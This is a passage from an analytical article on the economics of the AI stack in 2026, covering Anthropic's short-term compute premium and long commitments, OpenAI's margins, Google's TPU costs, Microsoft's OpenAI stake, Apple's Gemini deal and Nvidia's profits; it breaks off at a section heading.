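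$100 worth of Claude usage may have cost Anthropic as little as $15 to supply in early 2026, compared with about $60 the year before, based on Epoch AI's figures. Claude Code's cost advantage over rivals that pay for access to Claude, such as Cursor, would have grown accordingly. But for every $100 of revenue, Anthropic also spent about $40 on other computing, mostly to build better models.

### The third-quarter squeeze

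Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. It would have ordered capacity for the summer of 2026 between January and September 2025, when its revenue was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion a quarter, so it could hardly have planned for a quarter with $17 billion of sales. When demand outran its contracts, it rented more at short notice, spending $5.0 billion in the third quarter alone. According to the amendment, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, this short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts.

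A rough estimate from the accounts is that Anthropic paid about 50% more for short-term capacity than it would have under its long contracts. If revenue per computing dollar had stayed at 2.08, the third quarter's sales would have needed $8.2 billion of computing, but Anthropic spent $9.9 billion. If the entire $1.7 billion difference came from the higher price of short-term capacity, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for computing that would have cost $3.3 billion under its long contracts.

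That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic was also charging less for its own products. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back lowers the overpayment to $1.4 billion and the premium to about 40%.

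Demand may also have been weaker than Anthropic hoped. Mowshowitz thinks its models had a weak period, when users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If some of the new capacity sat idle or went to research, the premium was even lower.

Even $1.4 billion is more than half of the quarter's adjusted profit. Short-term suppliers received this money without owning a model or an application, because they had chips available when Anthropic needed them. Some of it compensated them for the risk that their chips would sit idle after a rental of a few months.

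SpaceX may have received a large part of the money, since Anthropic's monthly payments for Colossus add up to $3.75 billion a quarter. The contract runs to May 2029 but can end earlier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic may not classify it as short-term.

Renting the extra capacity was still better than turning customers away, because Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its computing expense rose by $4.3 billion. Computing went from 48% to 58% of revenue, but the adjusted margin fell by only four percentage points because the other costs in that measure grew more slowly than revenue.

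The third quarter is good evidence that scarce computing lets its owners take profit from a model maker. It is much weaker evidence for vertical integration, because Anthropic's problem was that it had secured too little capacity of any kind. It could have avoided the premium by signing long contracts as well as by owning data centres. To have its own data centres ready by July 2026, it would have needed to foresee the demand at least as early as it would have to sign those contracts.

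### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic has since secured much more. According to the November amendment, its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Press totals from October are lower and differ from one another, apparently because they count different sets of contracts. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

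That first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. To keep bringing in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, Anthropic would need sales of about $120 billion over those twelve months. The comparison is loose because lease payments don't always become expenses in the same year, but sales clearly have to keep growing fast. Sacra estimates that they were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

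Most customers have promised much less. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic's contracts often let customers cut their use or leave at short notice. At the end of September, its contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of the coming year's computing commitments. Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering cheaper tokens to companies that accept a fixed minimum over several years, giving up some margin for more certain revenue.

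Tully counts seven large supply contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by the token but pays for most of its computing whether or not anybody uses it, so it loses money when customers use the product too little. Cursor had the opposite problem in 2025, when heavy use caused its losses. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and its costs had stayed the same, its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion would have become a loss of about $850 million.

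In practice Anthropic could have dropped some of the short-term capacity, and it gives up that flexibility by signing long contracts. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 under a long contract, whether or not it is used, and $1.50 at short notice, paid only when needed. If Anthropic needs the unit with probability p, buying at short notice costs $1.50 × p on average, so the long contract is cheaper only if p is above two thirds. If the premium for short notice is 40% instead of 50%, p has to be above 71%.

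Anthropic could be that confident about next year's demand but much less confident about demand in 2035. Committing makes more sense if short-term capacity might not be available at any price, because Anthropic would then lose the sale as well. But chips keep improving, and if a company is tied to today's equipment, its competitors may be able to rent something better for less.

Customers do have reasons to stay. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, after accounting for those who left. Investors can see the size of the commitments in the filing, but Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it doesn't show how much of the contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use.

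Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover the first year's commitments twice, without counting any sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. Whether the computing will earn the money back is much less certain than whether Anthropic can raise it.

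### Towards its own chips

Anthropic is also moving down the stack. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is building up dedicated infrastructure that it expects to replace the expensive short-term computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a plan for Anthropic to have its own data centres. Tully calls the approach "hybrid" because in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips and equip a data centre that another company operates. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic would provide most of the capital even for data centres it doesn't operate.

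The largest step so far is $161 billion of five-year leases through Broadcom for systems built on Google's TPU chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported $36 billion vehicle that would buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic. In such an arrangement, Anthropic uses the equipment much as an owner would, while outside investors finance it.

These leases will change Anthropic's accounts. The company used to record the cost of cloud computing as the capacity became available. Accountants treat leased equipment more like an investment and spread its cost over several years. Repayments on many equipment leases also count as financing rather than operating cash flow, so the healthy cash flow of early 2026 will be a poor guide to later years.

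Designing chips would take Anthropic one layer further down the stack. According to Sacra, The Information reported that the company has a custom-chip team of 15 people, who use Claude in their engineering work. The Information has also reported talks with Samsung about manufacturing a chip. A team that small would need partners for most of the work, but Anthropic buys enough equipment to justify a large design cost. Saving 5% on equipment worth as much as the Broadcom leases would save $8 billion. A credible design might also help Anthropic bargain with its current suppliers, even if it never made many chips.

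Some suppliers already have a financial stake in Anthropic. The prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are mainly "strategic business partners". InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that in April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic. A supplier that owns shares bears part of the loss when its prices reduce Anthropic's profit, so it has somewhat less reason to charge high prices. But without votes it can't direct the company as it could after a merger.

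Google's position is the most complicated. It has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models under a commitment that grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers alongside its own competing model, Gemini. At least until they expire, long contracts protect Anthropic if Google ever wants to favour Gemini.

### How much comes from Anthropic's own applications?

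The value of integration to Anthropic depends on whether it earns more from selling a finished product than from selling tokens to another company that makes one. Its published revenue breakdown doesn't show this, because it separates sales by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue ($26.3 billion) came from usage charges and 21% ($6.9 billion) from subscriptions.

Subscriptions cover Claude and Claude Code, so Anthropic's own applications must bring in at least roughly a fifth of revenue. The true share is higher because large companies pay a fee for each employee's seat and then pay for use at the same rates as outside developers, so much of their spending on Claude Code is counted as usage charges. Claude Code's annualized revenue of $2.5 billion in February was about 13% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, but some of that comes from subscriptions, so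 it can't be added to the subscription share.

There isn't a good upper limit either. Cloud-marketplace customers provide more than 40% of revenue. Many of them build their own products on Claude, but a company can also use Claude Code through its cloud account. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of nine-month revenue, and knowing who they are would help show how much Anthropic depends on companies it also competes with.

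Separate revenue figures for model rental and applications wouldn't be enough to show whether the high gross margin comes mainly from one business or about equally from both. Anthropic would also have to report each business's computing, sales and support costs, and the price at which the model business supplies the applications.

### OpenAI's customers and costs

OpenAI also trains its own models, sells them to developers and runs applications built on them. Its Codex coding agent competes with Claude Code, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, whereas InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's comes from businesses.

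Free users have a large effect on gross margin. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and use $8 of computing, which gives it a gross margin of 60%. If it adds 900 free users who each use $1 of computing a month, its monthly costs rise from $800 to $1,700 while revenue stays at $2,000, and the margin falls to 15%. If advertising then brings in 50 cents a month per free user, the margin rises to 31%.

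OpenAI has begun testing ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude ad-free. That promise is easier for Anthropic to make because its revenue comes mostly from business customers.

Anthropic earns much more per user than OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion, according to Augment, which cites The Information. At that rate, OpenAI earns roughly $23 a year for each of its billion weekly users, including everything that businesses pay. Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers who pay less than $100,000 a year brought in about $230 each over the twelve months to September. That figure excludes the large companies that provide three quarters of Anthropic's revenue.

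OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so its latest full-year figures are leaked ones for 2025. They show a gross margin of about 43% and an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Anthropic's estimated gross margin that year was almost the same, at 40%, and it too lost more than its revenue. Over nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, but comparing that with OpenAI's 2025 loss could mislead, because finances in this business can change greatly in nine months.

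OpenAI is also moving further into chips. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design, with the first due in the second half of 2026. Designing its own chips could save OpenAI part of the margin it pays to Nvidia, although Broadcom and the manufacturer will charge for their work. The 2025 accounts predate any such saving, so the chips can't explain OpenAI's margin that year.

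### Integration or customers?

Anthropic and OpenAI own much the same layers. Both have leading models, a chat assistant and a coding agent. Both also sell to outside developers and have relied mostly on other companies' data centres. Integration therefore can't explain much of the difference in their results.

Anthropic's history supports this. By Parekh's reading of the prospectus, it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It owned a model, sold applications and rented its computing at both dates. The ratio fell because revenue grew about thirtyfold while the computing bill grew roughly sixfold.

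The type of customer explains part of that growth. A consumer on a $20 plan pays $20 however useful the model becomes, but a business that pays by the token spends more as it hands over more work. Anthropic had many such business customers when coding agents became good enough for long tasks. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) credit Claude Code with making Anthropic the clear winner in turning AI models into profit. This supports the case for owning an application, though OpenAI's applications had far more users.

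Free users explain only part of OpenAI's 2025 loss. Its costs that year totaled about $34 billion, including $7.5 billion for cost of revenue and $5.7 billion for sales and marketing. Subtracting both removes the computing for free users, whichever category OpenAI recorded it under, and leaves about $20.8 billion for research, administration and other expenses. OpenAI would still have lost $7.7 billion if serving and finding customers had cost nothing. Its research and other spending was very large relative to its sales, as Anthropic's was that year.

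Anthropic's way of booking cloud sales, which Futurum Group describes, also makes its gross margin look slightly higher. Overall, the evidence favours customers over integration as the explanation for the difference between the two companies, and research spending is a large third factor. A better test would compare both companies over the same quarters of 2026, with the cost of computing for free users shown separately. OpenAI's prospectus may eventually allow that comparison.

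### Can the margin last?

An 85% gross margin leaves rivals plenty of room to undercut. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices against Anthropic's now-public economics, and OpenAI has already sharply cut what it charges developers for its models. In one week of August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token counts favour cheap models, so these rankings show where high-volume work is going better than they show spending.

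PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving and that investors are covering the losses. If so, some of the competition may disappear when that funding runs out. But Anthropic has cut its own prices, which suggests that it doesn't intend to wait for that to happen.

A 10% price cut across all products would have reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $1.7 billion, equal to two thirds of its adjusted profit, unless customers used more as a result. Most of that money would have gone to the companies that build on Claude, or to their customers where those companies compete hard. Anthropic's payments for computing would have stayed the same.

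## Google, Microsoft and Apple: owning, sharing or renting a model

Anthropic and OpenAI started with models and had to find customers, whereas Google, Microsoft and Apple already had customers, through a search engine, office software and phones, and needed a model to offer them. Google trains its own model, Gemini, and runs it on chips it designs. Microsoft bought a stake in OpenAI and a licence to its models. Apple struggled to build a competitive assistant and now pays Google for a model based on Gemini.

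### How Google's chips lower the cost of a token

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. A company that designs its own chip can lower the hourly cost because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, although it still pays manufacturers and design partners. It may also process more tokens per hour by tailoring the chip to its models.

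Google has designed its TPUs (tensor processing units) for more than a decade. The best public estimate of how much they save comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells cost models of AI hardware. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, with two Nvidia chips running the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Ironwood's cost to Google at about $1.03 an hour. The other costs below follow from the speeds and ratios SemiAnalysis published.

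| Chip and buyer | Cost per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, used by Google | $1.03 | 9,364 | 3.1 cents |
| Ironwood, bought by another AI company | $1.21 | 9,364 | 3.6 cents |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | 8,903 | 5.4 cents |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 | 8,925 | 7.0 cents |

Google's cost per token is 43% lower with its TPU than with a B200. Almost all of this saving comes from the TPU's lower hourly cost, since the chip is only 5% faster. So Google's advantage comes mostly from not paying a supplier's markup. An outside buyer gets more than three quarters of the same saving, because Google's markup adds only 18 cents an hour.

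These figures are for chips that serve many users at once and answer each slowly, which suits the TPU. When each user gets 100 tokens a second, an outside buyer's saving over the B200 shrinks from about a third to 19%. Nvidia's chips also do better with a less precise number format that Ironwood doesn't support. Nvidia's large GB300 system, running software that splits the work between groups of chips, beat Ironwood by about 30% per dollar at medium response times, even at Google's internal cost. Google's engineers helped prepare the TPU tests, and Gemini may run more efficiently on TPUs than Qwen does. A similar 2025 estimate from SemiAnalysis, reported by The Decoder, put the cost of owning a TPU 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia GB200.

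Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, says in *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026) that Google's AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years, and that its own chips do so in half the time GPUs take. He didn't say which costs he counted. Leaving out the cost of the engineers who design the chips would make the chips' payback time look much shorter.

Few companies can copy Google because that design work is expensive. By the estimates above, a TPU saves Google $0.70 an hour compared with a B200, or about $6,100 over a year of constant use. If a chip programme costs $2 billion a year, Google would need to run about 330,000 TPUs to break even, and it runs far more than that. An application company with 10,000 chips would save $61 million a year, far less than the programme would cost.

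### What Google earns from the stack

Google puts Gemini into products that people already use, including Search, the Workspace office programs and Android phones. The separate Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Developers and companies also pay by the token to use Gemini. Paid use has grown quickly, according to the results of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

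| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini tokens per minute, sold directly | 16 billion | 22 billion | 32 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $24.8 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Cloud revenue growth on a year earlier | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Search revenue growth on a year earlier | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |

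Google Cloud's operating profit tripled from a year earlier to $11.1 billion in the third quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Its operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%.

This margin leaves out much of the cost of making Gemini. According to its annual reports, Alphabet doesn't charge the development of its general AI models to Cloud or any other division. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the divisions' operating profits add up to $45.1 billion, but the operating profit of the whole company was $39.7 billion. The $5.4 billion difference includes model development, fines and head-office costs. Charging all of it to Cloud would have cut Cloud's first-quarter margin from 33% to about 6%. That is the extreme case, because Search also uses Gemini and should bear part of the cost.

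Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. The company expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of its call with investors. Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after this spending, was negative in the third quarter, partly because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of TPUs for customers who had already signed contracts. Even so, the company now needs outside money. It raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

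Cloud's operating profit in the third quarter was $7.5 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Over a full year, that would be about $30 billion, which gives a rough estimate of a 15% return on the roughly $200 billion that Alphabet is investing in 2026. The true return could be higher, because some of the new data centres haven't opened and others serve Search. It could be lower, because much of the new profit comes from equipment that Alphabet bought before 2026.

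Google uses Gemini to protect its older Search business, where most of the gains have gone to users. AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July. In the third quarter, total searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, but revenue growth slowed. Alphabet's managers conceded that AI Mode earns less per search than the traditional results page, though they also blamed the slowdown on exchange rates and weaker advertising in some industries. If Search revenue had kept growing at 19%, it would have been about $4 billion higher in the quarter. Google is adding advertisements to AI Mode, so part of that shortfall may be temporary. In April, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the cost of core AI responses in Search had fallen by more than 30% since the switch to Gemini 3.

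Google might have lost even more without Gemini, because people could have taken their questions to ChatGPT. That avoided loss doesn't appear in Google's accounts, but it may be the largest part of Gemini's value to the company.

### Why Google supplies a rival

Anthropic competes with Gemini and is also one of Google's biggest computing customers, with commitments of more than $120 billion. According to SemiAnalysis, it has ordered over a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 outright and renting the rest. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs by 2029 than Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini.

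Google sells its own chips while it is short of chips itself. Pichai said in April that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. By July, Google was planning to rent capacity from outside suppliers such as SpaceX to serve large customers, at a high short-term cost, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Google would gain only a limited advantage by refusing to supply Anthropic with TPUs. By the estimates above, moving to Nvidia's B200 would raise Anthropic's cost per token by roughly a quarter to a half. Anthropic spent only about $15 on serving customers for each $100 of revenue in early 2026. If all of that work ran on TPUs and had to move, the $15 would rise to between $18 and $23, which would hurt Anthropic but not drive it out of the market. Google would lose its profit on the chips, and Anthropic would spend the money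 with Amazon or Nvidia instead. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it would damage its own investment.

But if replacement chips aren't available, Anthropic would have to turn customers away, and some of them might choose Gemini. Google's long contracts limit its ability to use this threat, but it decides who gets its uncommitted capacity. Pichai said that when he divides scarce computing, he starts with what the company needs to train frontier models, then plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud.

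Google seems to value getting its chips first more than being their only user. This fits Hart and Tirole's case of a buyer that merges with a supplier so that its own needs are met first when supply is short. Selling the remaining chips also gives Google greater economies of scale and helps it pay for the next generation, as Pichai said when an analyst asked about TPU pricing. Google announced four new TPU systems in a single year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), and outside buyers help cover the design costs.

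Google's TPU business is growing beyond a few AI laboratories. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and now installs the systems in customers' own data centres. TPUs also help companies that don't buy them. The Decoder reported an estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on Nvidia chips just by having TPUs as an alternative. If so, Google's investment moved some of Nvidia's profit to OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors.

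### Microsoft's share of OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2025. It got the right to use OpenAI's models in its products and a share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports put at 20%. The two companies have renegotiated the deal twice since then.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement under which Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, then worth around $135 billion, and kept its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. A second agreement, in April 2026, made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of the models, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft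 a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

These terms give Microsoft many of the benefits of owning a model. SemiAnalysis distinguishes cloud companies that only distribute someone else's model from those that own the model or can use it freely. Companies in the second group keep whatever the tokens earn above the cost of computing, and Microsoft is close to that position until 2032. The arrangement resembles the two-part price that Kwoka and Slade describe as a substitute for a merger. Microsoft paid a large sum early on and now pays mainly the running cost of each use, so there is no second markup.

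A shareholder also bears part of the losses. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced its net profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the stake added $207 million, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). On paper, the stake has been worth about ten times what Microsoft put in. This early investment in a supplier may be Microsoft's largest gain from generative AI. A company that buys shares in a model maker today pays a price that already reflects the success Microsoft bet on.

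Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI's models. It can't stop Amazon from selling them, and its own licence will run out. It has responded by developing its own models and chips. In August 2025 it released a test version of a language model, MAI-1. In January 2026 it introduced Maia 200, an inference chip that it says delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. Microsoft started late on models because its earlier contract with OpenAI restricted its freedom to pursue the most advanced AI on its own. Its chip programme is also much younger than Google's.

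Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to its Copilot assistant in September 2025, so its products aren't limited to OpenAI's models or its own. It has therefore largely avoided the lock-in that made some mergers unprofitable in Xu and colleagues' analysis.

### Who pays for Copilot?

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In April 2026 Microsoft reported more than 20 million paid seats, up from 15 million in January. The underlying software has over 450 million commercial users, so fewer than one in twenty had a paid Copilot seat. At the list price of $30 a month, 20 million seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year, less than 3% of Microsoft's current annual cloud revenue. Discounts would make the real figure smaller.

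Few companies have had better access to office workers than Microsoft, which already has contracts with their employers, software on their screens and permission to handle their documents. Yet most of its customers still haven't paid for Copilot. Some may be waiting for it to improve, and others use ChatGPT or Claude at work. Microsoft's existing distribution made it cheap to put Copilot in front of buyers, but did much less to convince them that it was worth $30.

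A flat price per seat also exposes Microsoft to the cost of heavy use, as it did Cursor and Harvey. Microsoft is adding usage-based charges. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers paying this way grew by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Use of agent credits on GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, more than doubled. Microsoft didn't give the amounts, so it isn't clear how much money is involved.

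The available evidence on margins is indirect. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Microsoft earned $45.9 billion of operating profit on $92.3 billion of revenue (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*), a margin of just under 50% and slightly higher than a year earlier. Its new Agents and Infra division earned $40.6 billion on $76.8 billion of revenue (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*). The division's 53% margin is well above Google Cloud's, but it includes Office subscriptions and old server licences, which were already very profitable before Copilot existed.

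But the gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business, a narrower measure, fell from 71% in the third quarter of 2024 to 68% a year later, and the company attributed the decline to building AI infrastructure. AI was earning a lower margin than the software around it. It can still increase total profit, but we can learn little about AI from the high margins of Office.

OpenAI is also a very large customer of Azure, whose revenue grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted German news page, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion for the quarter, but no stronger source confirms this. If the figure is right and most of the money was for computing, OpenAI provided more than a quarter of Azure's revenue. It would also have paid Microsoft more in three months than the $5.7 billion or so it earned from its own customers in the first quarter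 of 2026. The money would have come partly from OpenAI's investors, who included Microsoft.

Microsoft's future sales also depend heavily on OpenAI. In January the company said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that commercial customers had contracted to spend. The total has since risen to $677 billion. If a model maker runs short of cash, a partner that shares in its success and sells it computing will lose on both.

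### Apple's billion-dollar rental

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini. The models power features such as a more capable Siri. Apple runs them on its devices and its own private servers, so Google doesn't get Apple users' requests.

Neither Apple nor Google has disclosed the price of their Gemini deal. Bloomberg reported in November 2025, citing people familiar with the talks, that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as the cloud model Apple was using. The Information later reported that Apple may also use Gemini to train its own smaller models. Apple could then keep some of what it learned from Gemini, rather than only renting the model.

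In its 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, Apple made these gross profits:

| | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | $307 billion | 36.8% | $113 billion |
| Services | $109 billion | 75.4% | $82 billion |
| Total | $416 billion | 46.9% | $195 billion |

The reported fee is about 0.5% of the total, or 40 cents a year for each of the 2.5 billion devices that Apple says are in use. Apple also has to pay for the servers, but its capital spending on everything, from offices to factory tools, was only $12.7 billion that year, which is about what Google now spends in three weeks.

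Google also pays Apple. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's browser. That was for a different service under a separate contract, so one payment shouldn't be subtracted from the other. But Google paid roughly twenty times as much to reach Apple's customers as Apple reportedly pays for a leading AI model.

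Apple got the model cheaply because it could choose between suppliers. It had already connected Siri to ChatGPT, and it negotiated with Anthropic, which wanted several billion dollars a year, according to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. Google also had reasons to accept a low price. A deal with OpenAI or Anthropic would have put a competitor's model on the iPhone, and Google wants to stay on good terms with a company that sends it so many searches. If Google had been the only company with a good enough model, the fee might have been many times higher.

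### Can customers take the place of a model?

Apple's recent sales support the idea. It postponed its improved Siri in March 2025 because the software wasn't reliable enough, and for the rest of the year it had no leading model of its own. In the last quarter of 2025, iPhone revenue rose by 23% from a year earlier. Customers evidently didn't need the best AI to buy a new iPhone. They also have reasons to stay that a better model can't remove, such as their photographs, apps and long-standing habits.

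Cursor's customers had few such ties, and many could switch to Claude Code within a day. So owning the customer relationship is a good substitute for owning a model only if customers have another reason to stay. In Teece's terms, those reasons are complementary assets, and Apple's are among the strongest of any company.

But keeping an old profit is different from capturing the value that AI creates. Apple hasn't charged separately for its AI features, and nobody has shown that Gemini has raised iPhone prices or sales. If the new Siri is useful, its users get most of the benefit, much as they do with AI Mode. Apple may have spent $1 billion a year just to keep customers from leaving. That can be an excellent use of the money, but it doesn't give Apple any share of the growth that Anthropic has had.

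The arrangement also depends on people continuing to rely on Apple's devices. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen the month before for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed AI. Google disputed this, saying that total searches from Apple devices were still growing. If people start their searches in ChatGPT, Apple has less traffic to sell, even if they do so on an iPhone. OpenAI is also trying to reach people without relying on the phone, and in 2025 it bought a hardware company founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, to make its own devices.

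Apple can change suppliers when the contract allows, and it avoids the risk of investing heavily in a model that soon goes out of date. Its position would be worse if one model moved far ahead of the rest, because the owner could then demand a large share of Apple's device profits or keep the best version for its own products. Google, which sells Android phones, could do that, but for now it has several capable competitors willing to replace it as Apple's supplier.

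### Profits that came before AI

All three companies were extremely profitable before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. None of them reports its full profit from AI separately, but their annual reports allow a comparison of the years before and after.

| | Operating profit, 2022 | Operating profit, 2025 | Capital spending, 2022 | Capital spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $74.8 billion | $129.0 billion | $31.5 billion | $91.4 billion |
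| Microsoft | $83.4 billion | $128.5 billion | $23.9 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Apple | $119.4 billion | $133.1 billion | $10.7 billion | $12.7 billion |

(These are fiscal years, which end in December for Alphabet, June for Microsoft and September for Apple.)

Operating profit rose by 72% at Alphabet, 54% at Microsoft and 11% at Apple. The companies rank in the same order by how much of the model layer they own. This doesn't establish that integration pays, because the comparison covers only three companies and they differ in many other ways. Alphabet benefited as advertising recovered from a poor 2022, Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard, and Apple sells phones in a market where most people who can afford one already have one.

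Dividing the extra profit by the extra capital spending reverses the order. Apple's annual operating profit grew by almost $7 for each dollar it added to its yearly capital spending, Microsoft's by $1.10 and Alphabet's by 90 cents. This ranking is as unfair to Alphabet and Microsoft as the first was to Apple, because both companies are building for demand in later years and Apple's extra profit had little to do with AI.

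Profit in 2025 also reflected only a small part of the cost of the new equipment. Accountants spread the price of a server over about six years, so most of what Alphabet spends on servers in 2026 will reduce its reported profit between 2027 and 2032. By contrast, Apple records its fee to Google as an expense in the year it uses the model.

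## Nvidia, CoreWeave and SpaceX: profits from supplying computing

Nvidia's operating profit in the three months to 25 October 2026 was more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Nvidia sells chips, networking equipment and the software that makes them usable, mostly to companies further up the stack. It has no leading AI model and no mass-market AI application. Its profit is evidence that a company can keep a large share of the money in AI without owning either.

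The figures below come from Nvidia's own results and from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

| Quarter ending | October 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Operating profit | $36.0 billion | $53.5 billion | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
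| Operating margin | 63% | 66% | 66% | 67% |

Gross margin is a much better guide to operating profit for Nvidia than for a model maker. Anthropic had a gross margin of about 85% in early 2026 but still made an operating loss, because research used up its gross profit. Nvidia's research, sales and administration together cost $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, or 8% of revenue, so most of its gross profit becomes operating profit.

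The US Securities and Exchange Commission is looking into Nvidia's accounts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* relays reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The Wall Street Journal couldn't establish exactly what the inquiry covers. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, reports that the shares fell 14%. Jensen Huang had also resigned as chief executive, so we can't tell from the fall how worried investors were about the accounts.

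### Why customers pay Nvidia's prices

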